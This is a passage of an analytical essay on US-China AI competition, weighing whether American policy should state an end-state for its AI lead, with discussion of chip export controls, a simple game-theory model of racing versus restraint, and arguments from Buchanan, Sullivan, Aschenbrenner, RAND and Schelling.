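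The deterrence scheme also has a weakness. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, points out that companies have strong reasons to protect their data centres against hackers and saboteurs. If they succeed, a government could threaten a rival's project only with missiles, and would have to choose between tolerating the project and risking nuclear war.

The two proposals make incompatible assumptions about China. Amodei's plan depends on China tolerating the coalition's growing superiority until China accepts the terms, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China to attack the project. By their reasoning, a serious attempt at the Action Plan's "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance would be grounds for sabotage. The Action Plan also lacks Amodei's offer to adversaries who change course.

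### How much do rivals read into it?

Critics of the missing end-state worry most about how Chinese officials will interpret it. Buchanan knows this problem from his academic work on the security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look like threats to another. When Klein suggested that the chip controls had made China a more intense competitor, Buchanan replied that declining to sell the most advanced technology was not a declaration of war, and pointed to the talks in Geneva. Klein doubted that there was any misunderstanding, because he thought Chinese officials could see that Washington wanted to get there first.

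Katzke and Futerman use a simple game to show why each side's beliefs matter. Two states decide separately whether to race to superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1, because racing risks war and loss of control of the system. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, so a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 per cent chance that its rival will. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, restraint would be better only if the chance of the rival holding back were above 50 per cent.

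On this view, a government that wants its rival to hold back should make its own restraint believable. Talk of "unchallenged" dominance makes that restraint harder to believe. So does renaming AI "Super Intelligence", which makes an American plan to sell more chatbots sound like a plan to build the system China would have most reason to fear.

However, China can judge the United States by more than its words. Katzke and Futerman themselves wrote in 2024 that the dominant view in American politics favoured a general technological advantage, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that a country consistently bent on racing would hardly have approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. For now, American conduct probably reassures Beijing more than American language alarms it. This would change if AI began to improve so fast that Chinese leaders had only weeks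 to decide what the United States intended.

The American public hears the same language. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that China may feel forced to race if that story takes hold. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are pursuing AGI, but a company's ambition is weaker evidence that China is racing than a national programme would be.

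### Spending a lead

Another complaint is that a race without a stopping point discourages caution. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing leaves less time to learn how to control advanced systems, draws money and people away from safety research, and encourages secrecy. They quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

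Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has drawn the opposite conclusion. He argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead lets the leader be cautious, "cash in" some of the lead for extra safety work, and then negotiate from strength. Buchanan's idea of using the lead is similar. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not attack first and Washington would want to trade some of its lead for safety, and they doubt both assumptions. They see little concern in the Trump administration about whether superintelligence would pursue the aims people intend.

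That judgement is somewhat harsh, since Trump's order of June 2026 provides for companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new model before its release. But the requested wait is the same whether American companies are two months ahead or twelve. An official who wanted a three-month pause to deal with a dangerous discovery would have to explain why the country should give up three months of a lead that the President has promised to make decisive and enduring. If the policy included an instruction to use the lead for such a pause, the official could cite it.

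### Knowing when a control has worked

Without a stated purpose, officials can judge whether an export control is keeping chips out of China, but not whether it has achieved what it was meant to. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, earlier than the government did, and that he would have used a measure of performance density in 2022 that officials adopted only in 2023. Both changes are aimed at closing gaps in the controls and don't establish how far behind China had to be.

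The dispute over H200 sales shows that stating a policy's aim lets critics test the policy against it, whether or not they reach the right conclusion. Sullivan told The Verge that the sales were a gift to China, because chips were its main constraint. He then argued that they failed even on Sacks's terms. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, but Sullivan said Chinese companies could now put American chips in data centres abroad and use them to sell Chinese models to everyone else.

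### The case for leaving it open

Sullivan still defends flexibility, as he did when he launched NSM-25. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the government should prepare rules and tools now and decide when to use them as it learns more. The political scientist James Fearon makes a related point about superintelligence, asking how anyone can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

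The history of the chip controls supports Sullivan in one respect. Officials needed a better measure of chip performance within a year, and a published figure for the right size of the American lead could have become obsolete just as quickly. Rendall and colleagues concede that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. This is a good reason to avoid a fixed number, but officials with their tools ready still need to know which developments should make them act.

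Others think a lead is worth having whatever comes next. Buchanan told Klein that he would not want to live in a world where China had much more powerful AI for attacking and defending computer networks and the United States did not. A speaker on CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* listed better battlefield decisions and "tremendous economic benefits" among the reasons to be as far ahead as possible.

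These are strong reasons not to be behind, but a lead does not solve every problem that AI creates. In a February 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd described five hard problems that AGI would pose for national security. Being ahead would help with two of them, the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" and a broad shift in economic and military power. It would help much less with amateurs who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, or with AI systems that act on their own. The fifth problem is instability, which a race for the lead could make worse.

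Announcing terms early could also weaken Washington's bargaining position. If it publicly offered to sell China its newest chips in return for inspections of Chinese laboratories, Beijing might treat the chips as a starting point and haggle over the inspections. Aschenbrenner's advice to build the lead first and negotiate afterwards avoids this problem, but China may want American chips less by then.

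Thomas Schelling, an economist who developed much of the theory of nuclear bargaining, pointed out in 1966 that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that complying will prevent the punishment. "One more step and I shoot" does not deter someone who expects to be shot even if he stops. American officials can give China that assurance while keeping their exact terms private, by naming the kinds of restraint that would get it better access to chips. So far they have told China in great detail what it may not buy, but very little about what it could do to get those restrictions eased.
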